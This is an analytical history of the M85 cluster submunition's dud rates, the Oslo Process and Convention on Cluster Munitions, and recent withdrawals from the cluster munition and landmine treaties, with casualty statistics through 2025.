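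In April 2007 the ICRC brought more than 80 experts to Montreux to discuss cluster munitions. According to the ICRC's *Excerpts from the Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007), it was widely accepted that tests give optimistic results. King wrote that part of the summary, so it does not independently confirm his study. Weapon designers at the meeting said that more realistic tests were possible if someone paid for them, and King suggested compulsory testing like that for cars. Such testing might have produced better fuzes, but it would have been expensive, since each combination of charge, ground and weather would need thousands of submunitions, and testers would then have to search for duds in mud or undergrowth.

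The self-destruct mechanism probably reduced the failure rate somewhat. In a talk summarised in the ICRC's *Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007), King said that the M85 had failed significantly less often than the older American types. Clark thought that 25% of submunitions in Lebanon had failed, so the M85's rate of about 10% was a real improvement. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the mechanism, because the M85 was also better made. A comparison with the nearly identical Israeli submunition that lacked the mechanism would have been fairer. The researchers confirmed 11 sites where Israel had used that version, but published no failure rate for them.

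### Counting only the armed duds

Some manufacturers and governments wanted to count only armed duds, which they called "hazardous" or "dangerous". In May 2007 Germany proposed a CCW protocol that would limit these duds to 1%. If a test of 5,000 submunitions leaves 350 duds and 35 of them are armed, the failure rate is 7% but the "dangerous dud rate" is 0.7%, so the weapon would pass.

Israel Military Industries gave the M85's failure rate as 0.06%. The nine armed duds at Hjerkinn amount to a rate of about 0.1%, and King and colleagues put the rate in Lebanon at around 5%.

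Unarmed duds are not reliably safe to handle, which weakens the case for distinguishing them from armed ones. Norwegian defence scientists expected them to be safe, but when they ran 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport, 18 exploded. A farmer would rarely handle a dud that roughly, but a scrap collector transporting a truckload of them might come close. A single hammer blow could also arm one.

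### How many duds a low failure rate leaves

For one M85 shell, the difference between the test standard and the field estimate looks small:

49 × 1% = 0.49 duds

49 × 10% = 4.9 duds

Armies usually fire more than one shell at a time. At the lower failure rate, they leave an average of one dud for every two shells, and at the higher rate they leave about five duds per shell.

| Use | Submunitions | Duds at 1% | Duds at 10% |
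|---|---|---|---|
| One M85 shell | 49 | 0.5 | 5 |
| British M85 shells, Iraq, 2003 | 102,802 | 1,030 | 10,300 |
| All types, southern Lebanon, 2006 (high estimate) | 4 million | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| All types, Gulf War, 1991 | 20 million | 200,000 | 2 million |

A failure rate of 1% would have helped the Lebanese a great deal. It would have left 40,000 duds, less than a third of the number clearance teams had destroyed there by January 2008. But 40,000 is still a very large number to leave in orchards and gardens, and an army that fires ten times as many submunitions because it trusts them cancels out a tenfold improvement in reliability. Human Rights Watch had raised a similar concern after the invasion of Iraq, arguing that the promise of a low failure rate "lulled" British forces into taking less care with the M85.

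Governments that want to keep cluster munitions sometimes argue that all types of weapons leave duds. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied the reissue of the M85 study after Lithuania left the convention, responds with an example. If 10% of warheads and submunitions fail, 500 American ATACMS missiles with a single warhead each leave 50 duds, while 500 with 950 submunitions each leave 47,500 duds that a child can pick up.

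The British government kept the M85 for nearly two years after the war in Lebanon. In June 2007 the Labour MP Martin Caton proposed a Commons motion objecting that ministers classed it as a "smart" weapon and intended to keep it, and he cited unexploded M85s in Basra (Caton, 2007, *M85 Cluster Submunitions*). By February 2008 the ICRC was arguing that governments would have to prove that improved models would not repeat the harm of past wars (ICRC, 2008). A Foreign Office letter of 28 May 2008 still excluded the M85 from the "dumb" category because it had a self-destruct mechanism (quoted in Cooke, 2008, *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*). On the same day, the prime minister announced that Britain was withdrawing all its cluster munitions from service, including the M85.

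## From Norway's moratorium to the Convention on Cluster Munitions

Britain gave up the M85 submunition in the last days of a negotiation that Norway had started eighteen months earlier. Norway also had the M85 in its stocks and had defended it with the same claims about failure rates. The Norwegian government changed its policy in stages, some before the war in Lebanon and some after it, so the dates help show what the war contributed to the change.

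### Norway and Belgium before the war

Norwegian politicians had been arguing about cluster munitions since 2001. In October 2002, two F-16s on a joint exercise each dropped a cluster bomb on the Hjerkinn range, and both bombs missed the target area by at least 300 metres. The defence minister had not known about the exercise. The armed forces then prohibited cluster bombs on Norwegian soil and later scrapped their own, but kept their artillery shells, which they did not count as cluster munitions.

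In June 2005, the ethics council for Norway's state petroleum fund recommended that the fund sell its holdings in companies making key parts of cluster munitions, because the weapons scatter explosives over a wide area and leave duds. The government agreed, which made it harder to defend the Norwegian army's own stockpile of cluster munitions.

A coalition led by the Labour Party won the election that September and promised in its October 2005 platform to "work for the introduction of an international ban on cluster bombs". The new foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had run the Norwegian Red Cross, where Grethe Østern had briefed him about the weapon. The platform did not specify whether the army's shells counted as cluster bombs, and the government kept to its 1% limit for the time being.

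In February 2006 Belgium became the first country to ban cluster munitions by law, even though Belgian companies had once made them. It had also been the first to ban mines, in 1995. Borrie's history for UNIDIR, citing a Norwegian official, describes the 2006 law as an important spur to Norway. The law showed that a NATO member could give up the weapon, but Belgium's diplomats did not want to lead an international effort.

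Landmine Action and the Diana, Princess of Wales Memorial Fund organised a meeting in London in March 2006. Steffen Kongstad, the diplomat in charge of Norway's work on cluster munitions, attended to find out which governments might be useful partners. He had worked on the Mine Ban Treaty and was already thinking about a negotiation outside the CCW. Most of the other governments were nervous even about discussing one.

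At home, the pressure came from the broadcaster NRK. Its reporter Tormod Strand came across the subject by accident in Afghanistan, where he met a woman whose arms had been crippled by a Soviet submunition when she was a child. He was also surprised to see from a list that Norway still had cluster munitions. When NRK broadcast his findings about the army's "cargo ammunition" in the spring of 2006, campaigners ridiculed the government's position. On 13 June the defence minister wrote to five Norwegian charities to announce a moratorium on the shells until the army had tested them in September.

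The war began 29 days later. By then Norway had promised to seek a ban and had suspended its own use of cluster munitions, but the army could still have resumed using its shells by passing the test.

### What the moratorium did for Norway's campaign

On 24 October, Støre told parliament that Lebanon "clearly demonstrates" the need for stronger law and that Norway would lead other countries towards a prohibition. On 3 November, he and the defence minister extended the moratorium until there was an international ban. One of the army's two types of shell had narrowly missed the 1% limit in the September trial, and the other had met it. The government suspended both, which suggests that it no longer trusted the limit.

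The ministers said openly that the moratorium would give Norway "the necessary international credibility". Until then, Norway had been asking other states to give up a weapon its own army still hoped to keep. The moratorium let it show that it had already accepted a military disadvantage itself.

The new moratorium also gave Norway a stake in the outcome of the treaty talks. The June version would have ended with a successful test, whereas the November version would end only when a treaty replaced it. If the talks failed, Norway would be left with some 53,000 shells it had promised not to fire, while its neighbours remained free to use theirs. The commitment was political rather than legal, so a later government could have reversed it. But Norway kept it, and finished destroying 52,190 cluster munitions in June 2010, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban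 Policy*.

The moratorium was a precedent for campaigners elsewhere. Østern had seen this in June, when she told colleagues in the Cluster Munition Coalition that groups in countries that stocked the same types of cluster munitions should cite Norway's doubts. She also thought it important that the minister's letter did not mention the 1% limit, because a future treaty might have copied it.

Politicians also cited the precedent. When Switzerland wanted to keep its stocks, the Swiss parliamentarian John Dupraz told Swissinfo that its position "rings hollow, when Norway and Austria are calling for an immediate moratorium". Austria had announced its own moratorium at the start of the Oslo conference in February 2007, according to an agency report in the Mail & Guardian. The declaration adopted there included a request that states consider national steps.

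Norway's decision should have been most relevant to Britain, which had the same submunition, the M85, but it had the least effect there. Britain kept using the M85 for another year and a half.

### From the CCW to the Oslo Declaration

The war had little effect on the CCW at first. Two weeks after the ceasefire, EU members could not agree to mention Lebanon in their joint statement to a meeting of experts. Chris Clark's lunchtime presentation at the meeting made more of an impression. But on 14 September an American official told Arms Control Today that "none of the major countries are willing to proceed" towards a binding agreement.

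Six states (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden) formally proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Norway did not join them because it did not want to be tied to the CCW. Britain worked out a rival text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. It provided for one more meeting of experts. Hilary Benn, Britain's development minister, had questioned his government's policy in a letter to colleagues, which the press obtained two days before the review conference opened. Britain kept its position, and the conference adopted its text.

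This failure helped Norway. Campaigners had decided months earlier to call the conference a failure and press for a new process if it produced anything less than a mandate to negotiate. Sweden had also persuaded 24 other states to sign a declaration calling for a ban on types of cluster munitions that pose serious humanitarian hazards. When Norway announced its own conference, it used the list of signatories as its first guest list. The American delegation complained that going outside the CCW was "not healthy" for that convention. John Duncan, who led the British delegation, later said that Norway had undermined a deal he had put together in five days.

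Norwegian officials hoped that about 30 governments would come to the Oslo conference on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 49 did. At a campaigners' meeting the day before, delegates heard from Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost his hands and feet to an American submunition. At the conference, Østern showed a short film in which a photographer walks through a Lebanese field full of unexploded M85s. Norway's deputy defence minister, Barth Eide, argued that states should act before the weapon spread to more armies and armed groups.

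Forty-six states endorsed the Oslo Declaration, while Japan, Poland and Romania did not. The declaration committed its endorsers to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but did not specify which munitions these were. Støre's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause such harm. The draft declaration omitted "those", which worried Britain and other European states because the wording could now cover all cluster munitions. The agency report in the Mail & Guardian quoted the declaration with "those" still included.

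Norway's government had not asked for a total ban. Raymond Johansen, Støre's deputy, told Inter Press Service that it aimed to ban "certain cluster weapons". This vague wording probably explains why so many states could sign, including several that expected to keep their newer types.

### Handicap International's casualty studies

Governments needed casualty figures to decide what harm was unacceptable, but until November 2006 nobody had tried to count the casualties of cluster munitions worldwide. Handicap International, a charity that works with people disabled by war and wanted a ban, published the first study, *Fatal Footprint* (2006), five days before the CCW conference. The charity's press release said that civilians made up 98% of recorded casualties in 24 countries and territories, though the study's own summary puts the number of countries and territories at 23. According to the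 Mail & Guardian's *Civilians main cluster bomb victims* (2006), the study confirmed 11,044 casualties, including 3,830 deaths, and estimated that the true total could be as high as 100,000.

The charity's second study, *Circle of Impact* (2007), explains the method in more detail. Seven researchers collected records from at least 45 sources, including clearance databases, surveys, charities and news reports, for 25 countries and territories. The records covered well over 100,000 casualties of mines and other leftover explosives. The researchers counted only casualties they could attribute to submunitions and check against an independent source. They reported that 12,886 casualties made up 96.8% of the confirmed total, so the total was about 13,300.

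This method gives a reliable minimum but a poor estimate of the total, because most databases did not record which kind of explosive had injured people. Cambodia's database held more than 62,000 casualties but had recorded submunitions separately only since September 2006, so the study could confirm just 127 cases there. Cambodia therefore accounts for about 1% of the confirmed casualties, although American aircraft dropped at least 26 million submunitions on the country. In Iraq, a quarter of more than 21,000 records listed the device only as an unknown explosive remnant.

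The 98% figure also needs some care because it covers only recorded casualties, and hardly anyone records who is hit during an attack, when soldiers are more likely to be among the victims. The Lebanese records left out military casualties. When the charity told a military representative that it was shocked by the figure, he or she replied, "Why are you surprised?" The question was reasonable, since most of the people walking through fields after a war are civilians, but this also meant that the duds had almost no military purpose.

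Norway, Belgium and Germany helped pay for the second study, and all three had already restricted their own cluster munitions. The publicity was not always as careful as the counting. The charity titled its press release *Hundreds of millions of people affected by 440 million cluster submunitions* (2007), but the figure in the study's introduction is hundreds of thousands of civilians. The larger number may refer to the populations of the affected countries, but most readers would not take it that way.

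The studies made it difficult to deny that cluster munitions had harmed civilians in many wars. But few of the records identified the model of munition, so the studies could not show which types governments should ban. A state could accept that every recorded casualty had occurred and still maintain that its own submunitions were safer.

### How the burden of proof shifted

In the CCW, a government could say that its cluster munitions rarely failed without having to prove it. Critics had to show that the particular type was harmful, usually without access to test results or records of where armies had fired it.

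The states leading the Oslo Process (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) reversed this. They expected any state that wanted to keep a type of cluster munition to justify this publicly. Human Rights Watch and the Cluster Munition Coalition put the principle more strongly, arguing that negotiators should assume that all cluster munitions cause unacceptable harm and exempt a weapon only if a government could show otherwise.

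Richard Moyes of Landmine Action and the academic Brian Rappert, whose later analysis Borrie quotes, considered this a breakthrough. They compared it to the precautionary approach in health and environmental policy, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. Patricia Lewis, the director of UNIDIR, had made a similar argument in Oslo. She compared cluster munitions with avian flu and climate change, where the evidence was incomplete but good enough to justify action.

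Sweden told the Oslo conference that its BK-90 cluster bomb had a dud rate of 1% to 2% and left no dangerous duds. In the Oslo Process, Sweden had to prove this claim, whereas in the CCW it would have stood until someone disproved it.

It also gave the evidence on the M85 more weight. The study that Colin King, Ove Dullum and Østern presented at the Vienna conference in December 2007 covered too few shells to prove the weapon's average failure rate. But the governments defending the M85 now had to prove that it was reliable, and the study was enough to discredit the claimed rate of 1%. Some diplomats and officers complained about the small sample and the unusual conditions in Lebanon, but according to Borrie, they never produced adequate evidence of their own.

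Placing the burden of proof on governments also helped campaigners because they disagreed about what to ban. In January 2007, Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred to call for a ban on inaccurate and unreliable types, while Norwegian People's Aid, Landmine Action and others wanted to ban all cluster munitions. Campaigners could attack each exemption that governments proposed without first settling this disagreement.

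The arrangement affected only states that had agreed to take part. The United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed out, so they did not have to justify their stockpiles to anyone.

### What the treaty counts as a cluster munition

The final text sets no permitted failure rate. Article 2 of the convention covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions that release smoke or flares, produce electrical effects or are designed only for air defence. Any other munition with explosive submunitions is exempt only if it meets all five conditions in this table. The shell that Britain and Norway had wanted to keep meets none of them.

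| Condition | M85 artillery shell |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49 |
| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg | 0.292 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target | Falls unguided |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | A burning delay |
| Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it | None |

The limit on numbers reduces both dangers of the weapon. Nine submunitions cannot cover a village as hundreds can, and even with a failure rate of 10% they leave an average of fewer than one dud:

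9 × 10% = 0.9

The M85 shell leaves about five at the same rate. The requirement to detect a target is meant to protect civilians during the attack, and the two electronic features to protect them afterwards. Officials can check all five conditions from the design, without test-firing thousands of submunitions and debating whether results from a gravel field apply to other terrain, such as an orchard.

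Some of these ideas are older than the Oslo Process. When Norway's ethics council recommended selling the shares in 2005, it made an exception for "advanced munitions" with no more than ten submunitions, each designed to target an armoured vehicle. Its chair, the lawyer Gro Nystuen, later contributed to Norway's work on the treaty, so the council's exception may have influenced the text. Borrie credits the idea of using weight to Dullum, who thought of it after long discussions with Østern, almost a year before the final negotiations in Dublin.

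National interests also influenced the definition. Germany already intended to replace its older submunitions with ones that find their own targets, and it wanted the treaty to allow them. The ethics council had defended these weapons by citing their design and better fuzes, but field evidence had undermined the same kind of argument for the M85. The exception therefore required less proof than the campaigners' principle would have, although the small number of submunitions limits the harm if the designers are wrong.

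Even with the exception, Rutherford writes, the convention bans "virtually all existing cluster munitions". According to Corsi's *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation*, 94 states had signed by 4 December 2008, the day after the convention opened for signature.

### Was the war in Lebanon necessary?

Virgil Wiebe, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas who sat on the board of the Mines Advisory Group's American branch, called the Lebanon war "necessary but not sufficient" for the Oslo Process. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch gave it more weight. In Dawn's *Israel's Lebanon war showcased cluster bomb horrors* (2008), she told Reuters that Israel's use of the weapon in the last 72 hours of the fighting had "outraged the world". Clark thought his presentation to the CCW delegates was the real starting point. *Cluster Munitions: Ban Them*, an article on the Arms Control Association's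 website, describes outrage building over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq as well as Lebanon.

Borrie believes the war accelerated a change that was already under way in Norway. He also warns that the people involved tend to explain the treaty by whatever they saw most closely. The warning applies to him too, since he advised some of the governments leading the process.

Norway would probably have started some kind of negotiation even without the war. The coalition had promised to seek a ban nine months before the fighting, Kongstad was considering a separate process by March 2006, and the states that blocked talks in the CCW had opposed them before the war. But without the war, Norway might have found fewer partners. Reports from New Zealand's bomb-disposal troops in Lebanon helped persuade the country's minister, Phil Goff, that the weapons should be outlawed, and New Zealand later hosted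 one of the main conferences. Goff had also just taken charge of both defence and disarmament, however, which removed a familiar source of disagreement within the government.

There is a better case that the war was necessary for the treaty that states actually adopted in 2008. Without the war, Norwegian ministers could easily have spent months arguing about test results so close to their limit, and other governments would have pressed for an exemption for submunitions with self-destruct mechanisms. The best evidence against such an exemption came from Lebanon, and without it the treaty would quite likely have allowed the M85.

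Wiebe was right that the war was not enough to produce a treaty. Israel had also used cluster munitions in Lebanon in 1978 and 1982, and no treaty followed. Three months after the 2006 ceasefire, the largest users still refused to negotiate. China, Israel, Russia and the United States became more willing to discuss binding rules in the CCW during 2007, when they faced a rival process they could not block.

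## When civilian casualties did not bring or keep a ban

Israel's cluster munition attacks on Lebanon in 1978 and 1982 harmed civilians but did not lead to a ban. The same was true of the United States' earlier and far heavier use of the weapons in Laos and Vietnam, and of their use by NATO members in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. The largest military powers never joined either of the two treaties. Five European members have left the Mine Ban Treaty, and one of them, Lithuania, has also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

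### Laos and Vietnam

American aircraft dropped about 270 million submunitions on Laos between 1964 and 1973. The usual assumption is that 30% of them failed, which would have left about 80 million duds, twenty times the UN's high estimate of all the submunitions Israel fired in 2006. Nobody measured the failure rate across the country, but even a 5% rate would have left more than 13 million.

Few people outside Laos saw the harm as it happened, because the United States kept the bombing secret for years and most of the victims were farmers in remote provinces. Mennonite aid workers reported injuries from duds in the 1970s, but Handicap International did not carry out the first large survey until 1996 and 1997. A later government survey listed about 50,000 casualties of mines and unexploded weapons between 1964 and 2008, some 20,000 of them after the war. These results came too late to influence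 the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008.

The use of cluster bombs in Vietnam was publicly known during the war, and it led Sweden and six other states to propose a ban on anti-personnel cluster warheads in 1974. These states were concerned about fragments hitting people during an attack, not about duds, so they did not cite the harm from duds that later became the strongest evidence for a ban. The major military powers did not want the ban, and Sweden's group did not try to negotiate one without them. By official Vietnamese figures, leftover weapons of all kinds killed or injured about 100,000 people in the 25 years after the war.

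### Kosovo and Iraq

During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, American, British and Dutch aircraft dropped cluster bombs. One attack meant for the airfield at Niš hit the city instead and killed 14 civilians. By NATO's figures, about 1,400 cluster bombs containing some 290,000 submunitions fell on Kosovo.

Evidence about the duds came quickly. The UN opened a mine action centre in Kosovo that summer, NATO gave it the strike locations, and ICRC staff collected casualty reports from the villages. In 2000 the ICRC concluded that submunitions had caused about as many casualties there since the fighting stopped as anti-personnel mines had, and that their victims were much more likely to be children. Human Rights Watch had already called for a moratorium in December 1999, but no government offered to lead talks on one.

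Governments responded by trying to reduce the number of duds or clear them up rather than give up the weapon. In January 2001 the American defence secretary, William Cohen, ordered that submunitions entering production from 2005 should fail less than 1% of the time. In November 2003 CCW members adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war. It requires the parties to a conflict to record what they fire and help clear what does not explode, but leaves them free to use any type of cluster munition.

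CCW members were still negotiating that protocol when American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. They used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions, containing almost two million submunitions. In late April General Richard Myers, the most senior American officer, said there was only one recorded case of "collateral damage" from cluster munitions. His figures covered bombs dropped from aircraft, but ground forces had fired most of the submunitions. Human Rights Watch researchers visited Iraqi hospitals and neighbourhoods that spring and reported in December that cluster munitions had killed or injured more than 1,000 civilians.

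Humanitarian agencies asked for a freeze on use, and campaigners launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). But no government offered to host a negotiation, and Belgium's national ban came more than two years after the coalition's launch.

### What was new in 2006

| | Laos and Vietnam | Kosovo | Iraq | Lebanon |
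|---|---|---|---|---|
| First systematic casualty records | Decades later | Within a year | Within months, incomplete | Within days |
| Main proposal at the time | Ban on anti-personnel cluster warheads | Moratorium | Freeze on use | Treaty banning the most harmful types |
| International campaign against the weapon | No | Separate groups | Coalition, formed after the invasion | Coalition, three years old |
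| State ready to negotiate outside the CCW | No | No | No | Norway |
| Result | No rule on cluster munitions | Protocol on clearance | Same protocol | Convention on Cluster Munitions |

Rapid casualty records help explain why Lebanon attracted so much attention, but they cannot explain the cluster munitions treaty by themselves, because Kosovo had fairly good records within a year and no ban followed. Having the Mine Ban Treaty as a model is not enough to explain it either, because that treaty had existed since 1997 and a government could have copied its method after Kosovo or Iraq.

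The clearest difference is that Norway was ready to hold a negotiation that the large military powers could not block. Norway also had an organised coalition to work with. The CCW had already produced its compromise, the protocol on clearance, so governments that wanted to do more could no longer cite those talks as a reason to wait.

Who had used the weapon may also have mattered. After Kosovo and Iraq, NATO governments would have had to criticise their own attacks or those of close allies, whereas in 2006 they could condemn Israel's. This is hard to prove, since few ministers would admit to such a motive.

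Four wars are too few to establish which of these conditions a ban requires. The conditions also built on one another, since campaigners formed their coalition partly because of Kosovo and Iraq. The earlier casualties led to a protocol, a reliability standard and a campaign, and the campaign later helped to produce the treaty.

### Why the largest military powers stayed out

The United States, Russia, China and Israel belong to neither treaty. In a 2008 policy, the Pentagon called cluster munitions legitimate weapons with clear military utility. Its officials argued that one cluster munition could cover a wide target that would otherwise need many ordinary shells, which might do more damage to the surroundings. They promised to stop using types with a failure rate above 1% after 2018, then dropped the promise in 2017 because they had not found adequate replacements.

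Russia and China, which have long land borders and large armies, preferred to discuss cluster munitions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Israel valued them for hitting rocket crews spread over a wide area. These governments expected to fight wars in which the weapons might be useful, so they had more to give up than most of the states that signed.

Few of the governments outside the Mine Ban Treaty deny that mines harm civilians. Each year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty. In December 2024, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), 173 states voted for it, 14 abstained, including the United States and Israel, and only Russia voted against. China neither abstained nor voted against it. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but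 that security needs prevented them from joining. Egypt and Iran also objected that the treaty had been negotiated outside the UN. Singapore, which has not joined, voted for the resolution but argued that a blanket ban could be counterproductive.

The United States has stayed out partly because the casualties are in other countries, as its submunitions fell mostly on Southeast Asia and Iraq. But even severe harm at home does not guarantee that a government will join if it thinks it may need the weapon. Vietnam has an enormous number of victims but has joined neither treaty, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor still lists it among 12 states that have not given up making or acquiring anti-personnel mines. Laos joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions but not the Mine Ban Treaty.

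The treaties nevertheless seem to have restrained some non-member countries for a time. The last confirmed American use of cluster munitions was in Yemen in 2009, and in 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. That restraint has since weakened. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports allegations that Israel had used them in Lebanon and Palestine since 2023, and that Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran in 2026. Researchers could not verify either claim.

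### American weapons for Ukraine

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells containing submunitions. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells, and Russia had been using cluster munitions there since the start of its invasion. American officials stressed that Ukraine would be firing on its own territory and had promised in writing to avoid cities and record its strikes.

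They also said that the shells had a failure rate of no more than 2.35%, much lower than that of Russian submunitions. Earlier Pentagon figures for similar shells were around 14%. For a shell with 88 submunitions, the two rates give very different results:

88 × 2.35% ≈ 2 duds

88 × 14% ≈ 12 duds

The evidence from Lebanon is a good reason to doubt the lower figure, but the argument for sending the shells did not depend entirely on that figure. A government at war may accept 12 duds per shell if it believes it would otherwise lose the territory.

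Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the convention, said they disapproved, but they continued to support Ukraine. The United States announced several more transfers over the next fifteen months. In November and December 2024 it also announced that it was sending anti-personnel mines. This apparently ended the export moratorium of 1992, one of the first national restrictions on mines, and contradicted the same administration's June 2022 policy. Ukraine was a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids members to acquire such mines.

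Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and duds caused 117, so a lower failure rate would not have prevented most of them. These proportions cannot be compared with those from southern Lebanon, because the UN centre there did not count people hit during the attacks.

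### Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ministers argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out an effective weapon that Russia was free to use. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 and left the convention with 111 members.

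No state had left a humanitarian disarmament treaty before Lithuania did, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) noted. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), formerly Handicap International, said that the withdrawal "further erodes the humanitarian disarmament norm". One concern was that other governments would follow. Twelve days after Lithuania's exit took effect, four defence ministers recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They had probably been preparing this for some time, so the timing alone does not show that Lithuania's example persuaded them.

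### The five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty

The four ministers, from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, wrote in their joint statement of 18 March 2025 that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that Finland would leave too. He said that the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security in "a more versatile way".

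| | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Finland | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave notice | 27 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Left the treaty | 27 December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 20 February 2026 |

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the last two dates the other way round. The dates in the table are six months after each notice, as the treaty requires.

Some of the countries' own armed forces had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. In January 2024 the Latvian army assessed withdrawal and advised against it. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines were only a small addition to other barriers, did little against mechanised infantry and needed constant watching. The Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces wrote that they did not consider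 anti-personnel mines a critical capability.

These assessments weaken the governments' case but do not refute it. A commander who does not need mines today may want them in five years, and an army needs time to buy and train with them. The treaty's exit rule is another reason to act early. If a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. A government that might want mines in a future war therefore has to leave while still at peace. The negotiators presumably meant this rule to keep members in when the ban mattered most, but it also gives nervous members a reason to leave before they have to decide whether they need the weapon.

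The humanitarian replies focused on what mines do after a war. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, rejected the idea of "safe" mines and warned that the consensus against the weapon was "starting to fracture". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he was "gravely concerned" that the withdrawals would weaken the protection of civilians. At least 22 member states and the African Group also expressed concern. Lloyd Axworthy, whose invitation began the Ottawa Process, was one of 21 public figures who asked the five to reconsider. Finland, Lithuania and Poland still indicated that they would start producing mines.

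### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Under the accompanying bill, the suspension would last until the end of its war with Russia.

The bill relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Its drafters argued that Ukraine had joined the Mine Ban Treaty trusting in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States committed not to use force against Ukraine. They argued that Russia's invasion had destroyed that assumption.

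Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, drawing on an analysis by Human Rights Watch, considers the suspension unlawful. Members promise never "under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and the treaty allows neither reservations nor a withdrawal that takes effect during a war, so its drafters had anticipated that a member might be invaded. This is a strong reply, because an invasion can hardly release a state from a treaty that already provides for one.

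It is less convincing to object that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during armed conflict. Article 73 leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties and does not say that Article 62 stops applying. But that open question would not by itself justify Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty, which does not provide for suspension.

Ukraine's compliance was already in doubt. It had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stocks, and by June 2025 it was still investigating reports that its forces had scattered mines around the city of Izium in 2022. Posts by Ukrainian soldiers show that they have since used anti-personnel mines, though nobody knows how many. Russia has used them on a far larger scale, with at least 13 types identified.

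### The casualty totals for 2024 and 2025

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024: 1,945 died, 4,325 were injured, and the fate of nine is unknown. Some accounts leave out those nine and give a total of 6,270. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
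|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6,279 | 6,929 | +650 |
| Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 | −138 |
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 | +587 |
| All other countries | 3,235 | 3,436 | +201 |

Myanmar had the most casualties in both years, but its total fell, so it did not cause the increase. Syria's rise equaled 90% of the net increase worldwide. Many Syrians went home after the Assad government fell in December 2024. People returning to mined land had also pushed up casualties on the Afghan border in 1992 and in southern Lebanon in 2006. Neither Syria nor Myanmar belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty.

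The totals include many casualties from weapons the treaty does not ban, such as anti-vehicle mines, duds from cluster munitions and other unexploded ordnance. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, about a quarter of the total, and improvised mines caused 2,077. The totals exclude people hit by air strikes and shelling, so they leave out nearly all the cluster munition casualties in Ukraine.

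They are also minimum figures that depend heavily on who collects reports. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) listed only 745 casualties for Myanmar, all from the UN children's agency. By November, researchers had found another 1,146. That correction is larger than the increase between 2024 and 2025, so a modest change in the world total may reflect better or worse reporting.

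These figures cannot measure the effect of the withdrawals. The first three took effect on 27 December 2025, so the 2025 total includes at most five days when any of the five states was outside the treaty. None of the five was among the 40 countries with casualties in the June data. Casualties were already rising before the five announced their plans, from 5,757 in 2023, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* (2025).

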